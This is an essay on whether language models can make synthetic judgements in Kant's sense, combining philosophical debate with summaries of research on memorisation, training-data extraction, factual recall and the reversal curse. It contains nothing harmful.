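### Three kinds of containment

For Kant, a concept can contain a predicate. In logic, premises contain a conclusion if it follows from them. A corpus, or collection of texts, contains a sentence if someone wrote it there. Examples make these three senses of "contain" easy to tell apart. Suppose a user tells a model that a museum closes at five and that Inés will arrive at six.

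| Statement | Does the concept contain the predicate? | Do stated premises contain the conclusion? | Does a corpus contain the sentence? | In Kant's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bodies are heavy. | No | Yes, if someone has stated that all matter is heavy and all bodies are matter | Yes | Synthetic |
| Inés will find the museum closed. | No | Yes, the user's two statements | Presumably not | Synthetic |
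| No bachelor who keeps eleven parrots in Tromsø is married. | Yes | Yes, the definition of "bachelor" | Presumably not | Analytic |

Whether a judgement is analytic depends only on whether its predicate is contained in the concept of its subject, not on whether anyone has stated it before. "All bodies are heavy" is Kant's standard example of a synthetic judgement, and it is still synthetic when a model repeats it, even though it appears in the *Critique* and no doubt in many other texts that models have learned from. A model that only recited encyclopaedias would produce mostly synthetic judgements, because encyclopaedias are mostly about what the world happens to be like. The judgement about the bachelor with the parrots is analytic, although probably nobody has ever mentioned him.

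These critics are presumably bothered that the model got the sentence from somebody else. Near the end of the *Critique*, Kant describes a student who has learned a whole system of philosophy by heart and can recite every proof in it. He says that this student's knowledge is only "historical", and compares the student to "a plaster cast of a living human being". Kant's term "historical" describes recall much better than "analytic" does. It concerns how someone acquired a piece of knowledge, so it applies to analytic and synthetic judgements alike.

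A critic who treats the training data as one enormous set of premises, and calls everything that follows from them analytic, faces two difficulties. First, large collections of text contradict themselves, for example by stating in one place that the earth is round and in another that it is flat. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the data would "contain" everything, including every future discovery. Second, models write things that don't follow from any sensible selection of their data. When a model invents a court case, complete with judge and date, nobody wrote about that case and nothing people wrote implies it. This is no credit to the model, but it means the model is not simply drawing out what its data imply.

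The media theorist Shane Denson observes in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that a model works with statistical relations between tokens throughout and has no separate way of handling truths of meaning. This makes it harder to place models on one side of Kant's distinction. Denson briefly wonders whether models are therefore a material proof of Quine's view that there is no sharp line between analytic and synthetic truths. That conclusion seems too strong, because a system can produce different kinds of output by the same process. A pocket calculator has no separate way of handling prime numbers, but some of the numbers it displays are prime. Still, if Denson is right about how models work, nothing in the mechanism confines them to analytic judgements.

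### Drawing out consequences

The fourth premise also depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "extending knowledge". Kant means adding a predicate to a concept, while the critics mean telling people something they did not know. Frege's theorem about series told people something new, although Frege himself considered it analytic.

Alan Turing answered a similar idea from Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing (1950) considered the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily or not at all. He thought this view rested on a false assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. People who assume this go on to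 suppose that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". So even if everything a model wrote were analytic, we could still learn things from it that we didn't know.

### The same argument about people

Turing also attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. If these replace the training data and the prompt, the four premises imply that no person has ever extended knowledge either. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". People evidently have extended knowledge, so either at least one premise is false or people are exempt for some reason.

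A critic's best answer is that people have a different kind of input. They can weigh a stone, whereas a model trained on text has only what other people wrote about weighing stones. This fits Kant's view that experience lets us connect "body" with "heavy". It also identifies a real limit, since a model cannot learn from text what a particular stone weighs if nobody has weighed it.

But this answer gives up the original argument, which was that anything fixed by its inputs cannot extend knowledge. The critic now says that it can if the inputs are of the right kind. It is also doubtful that text is the wrong kind. Historians make discoveries from archives that other people wrote, and most people who know the distance to the sun have never measured it. Denson argues that language connects models to the world indirectly, with people serving as a model's "exteriorized senses". Models with cameras,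 instruments or laboratory data also get more than text. The critic is still right that somebody or something has to make the observations. This limits a model that has only text, but many questions depend on observations people have already made, and questions in mathematics need none.

Egginton (2023), in *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, offers a different reason to exempt people. He argues that a being whose thinking consisted entirely of instructions could not tell its information from the world. If you relived a childhood day exactly as it was, you would not be remembering it, because remembering requires some distance from the day. Egginton thinks people keep such a distance from the present too, which lets them compare alternatives and choose. He argues that a program that selects a next word or a chess move cannot choose in this sense, because it "has already traveled down all roads".

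This description of the programs is wrong. Chess has far too many possible games for any computer to explore them all, and a language model assigns probabilities to the next token without going through the texts that might follow. Egginton may be right that models lack a self that stands back from its experience, but he would still need to show that finding something out requires one, and his examples concern memory, choice and regret. He also grants that nothing in Kant rules out a machine with such a self.

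### Does a model judge at all?

Egginton's point about models' distance from experience is related to a deeper Kantian objection. Perhaps a model does not judge at all, and so makes neither analytic nor synthetic judgements.

For Kant, a judgement combines ideas into a claim about an object. Someone who notices that lifting a body goes with a feeling of pressure has only linked the two in their own mind, whereas the judgement that the body is heavy is supposed to hold whoever lifts it. Kant thinks this judgement requires a single consciousness that holds "body" and "heavy" together, which he calls the unity of apperception. If one person thinks "the body" and another thinks "is heavy", neither has thought that the body is heavy. The judgement also requires intuition, which gives it a particular object to be about. A language model appears to lack both the unity of apperception and intuition.

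*Inferential Limits of Machine's Intelligence* (Vollet, 2024) develops the objection using the philosopher Michael Dummett's view that understanding a statement means knowing what would justify it and what follows from it. Vollet accepts that a machine could do as well as a person on any test of this knowledge, but he thinks Kant shows how they still differ. On his view, a person grasps that "heavy" and "not heavy" exclude each other in the object, while a machine has only learned to associate them with opposite circumstances. Kant remarked that instruction can make even "a dull or limited head" learned without giving it the power of judgement.

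Vollet concedes that there seems to be no fundamental reason why machines could not do what people do here, and claims only that present ones cannot produce this unity spontaneously. He does not examine any particular machine to support this claim. In an appendix he lists problems he leaves open, including how a machine could go from following instructions to being aware of their content, and how introspection can avoid a circular, human-centred idea of intelligence. Some researchers have tried to build this unity into machines. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans describes a program designed from Kant's account of the mind. It connects raw sensory inputs until they satisfy a set of formal conditions for a unified experience. Kantians would dispute whether satisfying those conditions amounts to apperception.

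One can also set aside whether a machine really judges and ask what kind of judgement its output would be. Seo (2026), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*, does this with Kant's table of the forms of judgement, which sorts judgements by quantity, quality, relation and modality. Suppose a network outputs 0 for a picture without a human face. This could mean "the picture does not show a human face" or "the picture shows something other than a human face", which Kant counts as different forms, and the number doesn't tell us which. Seo's main example is modality, the difference between what may be, what is and what must be. Networks usually end in a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores z into probabilities:

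pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "dog" scores 1 and "cat" scores 1.53, softmax converts these scores to 37% dog and 63% cat. Seo argues that this forces every output to be a judgement of possibility, even on matters of fact or logic.

This works better for picture classifiers than for language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, but the finished sentence has its own modality. "Two and two must make four" states a necessity even if the model gave "always" almost as high a probability as "must". Seo's table also doesn't include the distinction between analytic and synthetic judgements, so his argument doesn't support critics who are sure that the outputs are analytic.

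Even if Vollet is right that models do not judge, people could still find things out by using them. A thermometer doesn't judge anything, yet we learn the temperature from it. A proof is reliable if its steps follow from one another, and mathematicians or a proof checker can establish this without knowing whether its source was conscious. The objection may well matter for whether a model *knows* what it has found and for who deserves the credit.

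### Synthesis without a self

Other philosophers deny that the lack of a self counts against models. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) takes the word "synthetic", which often means "artificial" when applied to machine-made text, in its older sense of putting things together. Kant describes this synthesis as combining different representations and grasping them in one cognition. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and combines these lists layer by layer. Fazi argues that this is a search for unity, and that its result is a stable, if imperfect, whole.

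In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replies to Denson that the unity is "of a structure, not of a self". She thinks this is compatible with Kant, because the "I" in his "I think" is a formal condition of thinking, which he calls "wholly empty of content", and not a particular person with a body and a past, so it need not be human. She does not claim that models imitate human thought, and she reserves judgement on whether they understand anything.

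Fazi's bolder claim is that the representations a model builds make up "a world", with its own coherence, rather than the world. This is because the model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

Denson agrees that models perform synthesis but rejects the separate world. He borrows an argument from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can recognise something as a language only if we can translate much of it. Davidson thought we can do this only by assuming that its speakers talk about much the same things as we do. When we catch a model inventing a book, we assume that its sentence was about the books in our libraries, since otherwise it would not be a mistake. Denson also sees no need for anything like an "I think", even a purely structural one. He prefers the early view of Jean-Paul Sartre that experience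 is unified without a self behind it.

Fazi answers that the mistake exists only for us. For the model, she writes, outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its own encodings. She compares models to visitors from another planet, who would bring their own world with them even if we managed to build a shared one.

Denson's view is more useful for deciding whether models can extend knowledge. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold forty tonnes, the answer is useful only if it is about that bridge and could be wrong about it. If truth meant coherence with a model's encodings, an invented court case would be as true as a real one. Denson's argument shows that models' sentences are on the whole about our world, but, as he says, this doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is true or refers to anything.

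It is also unclear where in a network the synthesis would take place. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) applies Fazi's idea to image generators and finds no single layer responsible for the whole output, and so no synthesis "in a strict sense", only one spread over several specialised representations. Fazi's notion of a structural unity allows for this, but almost any network with many layers would then qualify, which makes the notion harder to test.

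Performing synthesis is different from making synthetic judgements. Kant held that every analysis presupposes a synthesis, because the mind can only take apart what it has first put together. Even the analytic judgement "all bodies are extended" therefore depends on synthesis, so Fazi's account of synthesis in models could be right even if they produced only analytic judgements. In *Machines That Create*, Fazi (2025) returns to the claim in her 2018 book that computation can be "productive of ontological novelty", meaning that it can bring something new into existence. That claim needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the idea that models combine representations.

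### An experiment with a square circle

At least one researcher has tried to apply Kant's distinction in an experiment. In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) trained two sets of extra weights for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. He trained the "analytic" set on 950 tautologies and dictionary definitions, such as "Every dog is a canine", and the "synthetic-conflict" set on 110 examples stating that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle.

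He then put seven kinds of question about Artifact Alpha to the original model and to both trained versions, with 500 trials for each. He used a set of rules to sort the answers by their wording. Answers that merged the two shapes, with words such as "cylinder", "cone" or "squircle", fell from 9.0% in the original model to 1.0% in the version trained on the contradiction. Answers that chose one shape rose from 3.6% to 30.8%. Amouhadi interprets this through the ideas of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who argued that real thinking begins when we meet something we cannot recognise. On this interpretation, the original model treated the square circle as a problem and invented a solution, and training on the contradiction as a fact destroyed that ability.

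The experiment fails as a test of Kant's distinction because a contradiction is not a synthetic judgement. We can deny a synthetic judgement without contradicting ourselves. "Artifact Alpha is a square and a circle" contradicts itself, so by Kant's test its denial is analytic. Amouhadi states the distinction correctly, with Kant's own examples about bodies, but the sentences he used for the "synthetic" version are false by their meaning alone. A synthetic judgement would have been, for example, "Artifact Alpha weighs two kilos".

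The two versions also differed in much more than the type of sentence. The analytic version went through its 950 sentences three times. The conflict version had 50 training steps on its 110 examples, with the underlying model compressed to four bits per weight. Its learning rate was ten times as high, which means much larger adjustments to the weights. Any of these differences could change how a model answers. Amouhadi never reports how often the analytic version merged the shapes or chose between them, so the two versions' answers can't be compared. He reports only that the analytic version's internal states, measured at the last layer, clustered separately from those of the original model and the conflict version, which shows only that training changed the model.

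The results for the conflict version have a simpler explanation, too. After training on the words "square" and "circle", a model will probably use them more and other words less. Amouhadi describes choosing one shape as the model's overwhelming strategy, but it did so in only 154 of the 500 answers. Another 136 fitted none of his categories, and he read 50 of those and found 39 evasive. If the categories cover every answer, about 200 remain, and in most of them the model must have affirmed both shapes, as the training sentences did.

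The original model may not have invented its answer, "cylinder", either. One question was which solid object could have both square-like and circle-like properties. A cylinder can look square from the side and round from above, and Amouhadi concedes that the model may have learned this link from geometry textbooks. The answer also doesn't solve the contradiction, since a cylinder is neither a square nor a circle.

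A fairer experiment would train one version on sentences such as "Artifact Alpha is a square and has four corners" and the other on sentences such as "Artifact Alpha is a square and weighs two kilos", with the same number of sentences and the same settings for each. It would then test both versions on things not stated in either set.

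## How much of what a model says is recalled from its training data?

A sentence's origin determines whether it is recalled, but not whether it is analytic. Most tests for recall detect copied wording, but a model can also recall a fact, such as the date of a battle, in words that nobody has used before. Tests of wording and tests of facts therefore give very different results.

### Continuing a passage

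In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including some with people's names and phone numbers. Researchers call this extractable memorisation, meaning that some prompt makes the model output the passage. To test for it, they usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

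A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't prove memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. Most people can finish "ladies and" without remembering where they read it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. It compared Wikipedia passages from the training data with passages from articles written later. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the new ones, which it cannot have memorised. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, and the single match among the new passages turned out to be older text. A match is therefore good evidence of memorisation only when it is long.

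Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition with two conditions. The model must give the passage a higher probability than it gives to comparable text it has never seen, and it must be almost certain to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. The two conditions can give very different results. Using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they scored every 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* and compared the scores with those of a newer book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older texts, nothing in the newer book scored above 10⁻²¹, an average probability of about 0.38 per token. By the first condition alone, the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, and within 100,000 attempts the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. For another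 book in the training data, *Killer Instinct*, they found practically no memorisation.

Companies train their public models not to recite books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long texts from four such models in 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These are extreme cases, since the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. Even with this selection, most of their attempts on eleven books in copyright yielded 10% of the text or less.

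Repetition explains much of the difference between books, because models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The range is wide partly because tests differ in how exact a copy must be. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly under the test's settings, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with up to five tokens changed.

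### Searching the training data

Extraction tests show what a model can reproduce when somebody tries to make it. To find out what it reproduces in ordinary use, researchers can search all of its training data for the words of an answer, if the developer has published that data. They first build an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, uses such an index to find the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data.

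Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, applied this method to three models and 200,000 outputs. The index for the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, took up 52 terabytes. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data:

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
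| A sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Without a prompt, the models produced mostly software licences, code and other boilerplate. They rarely copied long passages when prompted with an ordinary sentence. However, all three were base models, which have not been further trained to answer questions, and the search could not detect paraphrases.

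*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models whose training data is secret, using ten terabytes of web text as a substitute for that data. It counted much shorter matches, of at least 50 characters, or about ten words. Between 7% and 15% of the models' text lay inside such matches, and over 27% when the prompt asked for an encyclopaedia entry. Some of this is stock phrasing. When the models wrote news articles about events after their training, which they could not have memorised, the share was still more than half as high as for events they had read about. Human writing on the same kinds of task overlapped less with the web, except for some film reviews that were plainly plagiarised.

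### Influence functions

Searching the training data for matching words misses documents that taught the model a fact in different words. Ideally, researchers would train the model twice, once with the document and once without, and compare the answers. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes such a measure, counterfactual memorisation, which is the expected change in a model's loss, or prediction error, on a text when that text is left out of training. But retraining a large model for every document would take too much compute.

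Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work Shalizi cites as evidence of retrieval, applied them to models of up to 52 billion weights. The method asks how the answer would change if one document *z* counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) ≈ ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training penalty, and ∇L lists how the penalty for a text changes as each weight changes. The influence is positive if the same small changes to the weights would make both the document and the answer more probable. H is a matrix that describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

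Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many training documents, so the answers did not look like recitations of a few of them. In larger models, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the answer, while in smaller models they often shared only a few words with it. A document's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned the two parts of a fact in the opposite order from the question and answer. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues used the method to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but usually not the answer to a mathematical one. For mathematical questions, they often showed how to solve problems of the same kind.

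Influence spread across many training documents is weaker evidence against recall than it may seem. Thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, so leaving out any one of them would have almost no effect on the answer "Paris". Each document's influence would be tiny, even though the model has recalled the answer. Influence functions are better at finding the most influential documents than at measuring how much of an answer is recalled.

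### How much text fits into the weights

A model's weights limit how much it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on sequences of random tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a program could use a model's probabilities to compress a sequence from 704 bits to 100, the model had memorised 604 bits of it. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

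Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate holds for a model of that size, then:

- capacity: 8 × 10⁹ weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits
- capacity per training token: 2.9 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 0.002 bits

Ordinary text is far easier to compress than random tokens, but even with a good model of the language, recording a passage exactly takes roughly two bits per token. At that rate the weights could hold about 14 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the training data, if they held nothing else. OLMo 3 32B has four times as many weights and a smaller training collection of about 6 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives 1%.

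Other estimates of capacity differ. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per weight for invented biographical facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.8 bits for small models trained on random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues think such figures are too low because the models were not trained for long enough or with the best settings. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. But they tested at most 49,920 facts, and their count of weights excludes a table that has an entry for every person, place or thing and that grew with the number of facts.

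Better training could not change the conclusion about text. The weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 32 gigabytes on disk. Even if every bit were used to store text, they would hold less than 1% of the training data.

Facts need much less room. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so at 2 bits per weight, 8 billion weights could in principle hold 800 million such facts. In practice, models may need far more weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that storing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion weights. Still, a model can keep a large share of the facts in its training data while losing nearly all the wording.

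### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) presented a Google Research study in August 2026 that tries to tell these cases apart. The full paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

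One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has *encoded* this fact, the researchers use two prompts. In one, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before the bassist's name. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of that opening. The model passes if more than half of its answers to either prompt are correct. To test whether it *knows* the fact, the researchers remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded more conversationally. The model passes if more than half of its answers to each of the four questions are correct.

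The researchers test knowledge with and without "thinking", meaning text that the model writes for itself before it answers. They test encoding only without it, so that the model has less chance to work the answer out. This gives five categories:

| Category | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
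| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Among the open Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures did not shrink in the same way, and made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

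Recall was worst for obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when it was reversed. But when given four answers to choose from, nearly all the models did at least as well on reversed questions as on those in the original order, so they could recognise the right answer even if they could not produce it.

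The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. If a model passed each question independently, with a probability of 96% for popular facts and 89% for obscure ones, it would pass all four for 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the obscure ones. Those are almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's scores, and they are much further apart than 96% and 89%. Results for different questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. The study shows that a model often has an answer available in one setting and fails to give it in another, but it is less clear that a third of the facts are "lost" in any stronger sense. Facts from Wikipedia are also about the easiest for a model to have stored, because many other pages repeat them.

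### Why "Let me think" helps

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the stronger models had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because recalling a simple fact, such as who played bass in a band, shouldn't require step-by-step reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a second Google study, investigated why thinking helps. It used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. With thinking on, the models were more likely to give a correct answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. On one set, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions that the open model Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once.

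One possible reason is that thinking gives the model more computation. Each extra token takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. To test this, the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To check whether the gain came only from turning thinking mode on, they also tried the sentence just once. That helped less, which suggests that the extra computation itself was useful. For example, the model gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame after one "Let me think.", but correctly answered 2018 after many.

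But meaningless text never helped as much as real thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens, so the content of the thinking must matter too. The thinking seldom contained a chain of reasoning but often contained related facts. The researchers extracted these facts and deleted any that gave away the answer. With thinking switched off, the model did clearly better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, without the facts it named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. Given a list of the first nine kings, which it had written while thinking, it correctly answered Birendra. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) compares this to the way one idea brings related ones to mind in people. The example isn't pure recall, though, because the model also has to work out that the tenth king is the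 one who follows the nine listed.

The facts a model writes down in its thinking can be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all of these facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with true facts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%, so false facts are a modest part of the problem. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not by default reason in the best way for recalling facts, and that training with automatic checks of the answers can improve this.

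### The share of answers that is recall

By a rough estimate from the August study, at least about 94% of the Wikipedia facts that the two leading models knew count as recalled. The models had encoded at least 95% of the facts tested, and at most 12% could not be recalled even with thinking. So at least 83 facts in 100 were both encoded and known, and at most 5 in 100 could have been known without being encoded. For short questions about such facts, the critics are right that the model returns what people wrote.

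The estimate counts every encoded fact as a recalled one. But a model that has stored an answer may still work it out from other facts, and the Wikipedia extract in the encoding test may help it guess. The 94% also does not apply to longer answers, which explain facts, compare them or apply them to a user's situation. For these, researchers have only figures for copied wording, such as the 7–15% for chat models. Those figures include stock phrases that anybody might write and leave out every fact that a model states in its own words. No method yet measures how much of a long answer is recalled. Developers of the leading models also keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a particular statement was in it. To show that a model has inferred something, researchers need facts that they know were not in its training data.

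## Can a model infer what its training data never stated?

Researchers can be sure that a fact was not in a model's training data if they invented it. They can train the model further on invented facts, then ask about something that follows from those facts but that none of the training texts stated. In a 2023 experiment of this kind, models failed at an inference so easy that people hardly notice making it.

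### The reversal curse

Anyone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. To find out whether models can do the same, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each fact came in 30 different wordings. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

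| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders did not change this.

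A similar gap appeared in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but early Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

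The likely cause is the training penalty, which for the sentence about Daphne Barrington depends on how well the model predicts the description from the name, not the name from the description. Training therefore doesn't adjust the weights to store the fact in the reverse direction. Similarly, a printed phone book is sorted by name, so finding out whose number we have could take days. The problem disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, and GPT-4 could then reverse it without difficulty.

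A fair test needs the right inverse relation, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. The inverse of "dogs are mammals" is "mammals include dogs", not "mammals are dogs". Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks throughout a text instead of always predicting the next token, are less prone to the reversal curse. The failure therefore seems to come from one way of learning from text rather than from all such learning.

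The gap is also smaller for well-documented facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reversing the question lowered GPT-5's score by only about nine percentage points, presumably because many texts state such facts in both orders. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more text will not remove the problem, because most facts remain rare however much text there is. They trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. This helped a great deal, but it works by supplying the missing direction, so the model still does not have to infer it.

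### Two facts that do not combine

Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that a blick is a kind of dorn and that dorns are warm-blooded, and is then asked whether a blick is warm-blooded. If the prompt also states both facts, the network can find "blick" in the first, see that it is a dorn, and then find "dorn" in the second. If the facts are only in the weights, the question doesn't mention dorns, so the network has to retrieve "dorn" and then use it to retrieve "warm-blooded", all in one pass through its layers. If the layers that store facts about dorns come early in the network, they have probably already run by the time it retrieves "dorn". A model that first writes "a blick is a kind of dorn" avoids this problem because "dorn" is then part of its input, and it can retrieve "warm-blooded" in a later pass.

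Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained a model to answer questions whose answers follow from its training data but do not appear in it, an ability called latent generalisation. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first learned about 350 invented categories from 7,140 encyclopaedia-style documents. The researchers then gave it a few examples of useful thinking, written by another model that had access to the answers. Finally, they trained it on 974 practice questions using reinforcement learning, which is training on feedback. They also had the model learn a second set of invented categories, but gave it no practice questions about those.

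The habit carried over to the second set. Thinking helped a lot when an answer followed from a chain of stored facts. On questions like the one about the blick, the model did about as well as when it had all the documents in its prompt. The researchers also tried adding inferred facts to the training data, but this didn't measurably improve results on the second set.

Reversals remained hard. Without thinking, the model could not get from a description back to an invented name even in 16 attempts. When allowed to think, it sometimes succeeded by recalling people one by one until it found a match. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through more than twenty other people, recalling what each had done, before it reached Dominic Mullins. We would have to search a phone book the same way to find the name for a given number. This method works only if the right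 name comes up and the model remembers that person correctly. The results stayed well below those with the documents in the prompt.

The method relies on models often being able to recognise an answer they cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to confirm correct answers before they learned to give them. After further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked, but many still confirmed the old one. Both answers can be true in some cases, since a disease can have two cures. Where only one can be true, a model should infer that the old answer is out of date, because texts that report a change seldom state this.

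### A city identified by its distances

Models have also drawn much harder conclusions without any thinking. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a label such as "City 50337". One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Circles around two known cities cross in at most two places, and a third distance usually settles which is right. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the labelled place and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not just match a figure it had memorised.

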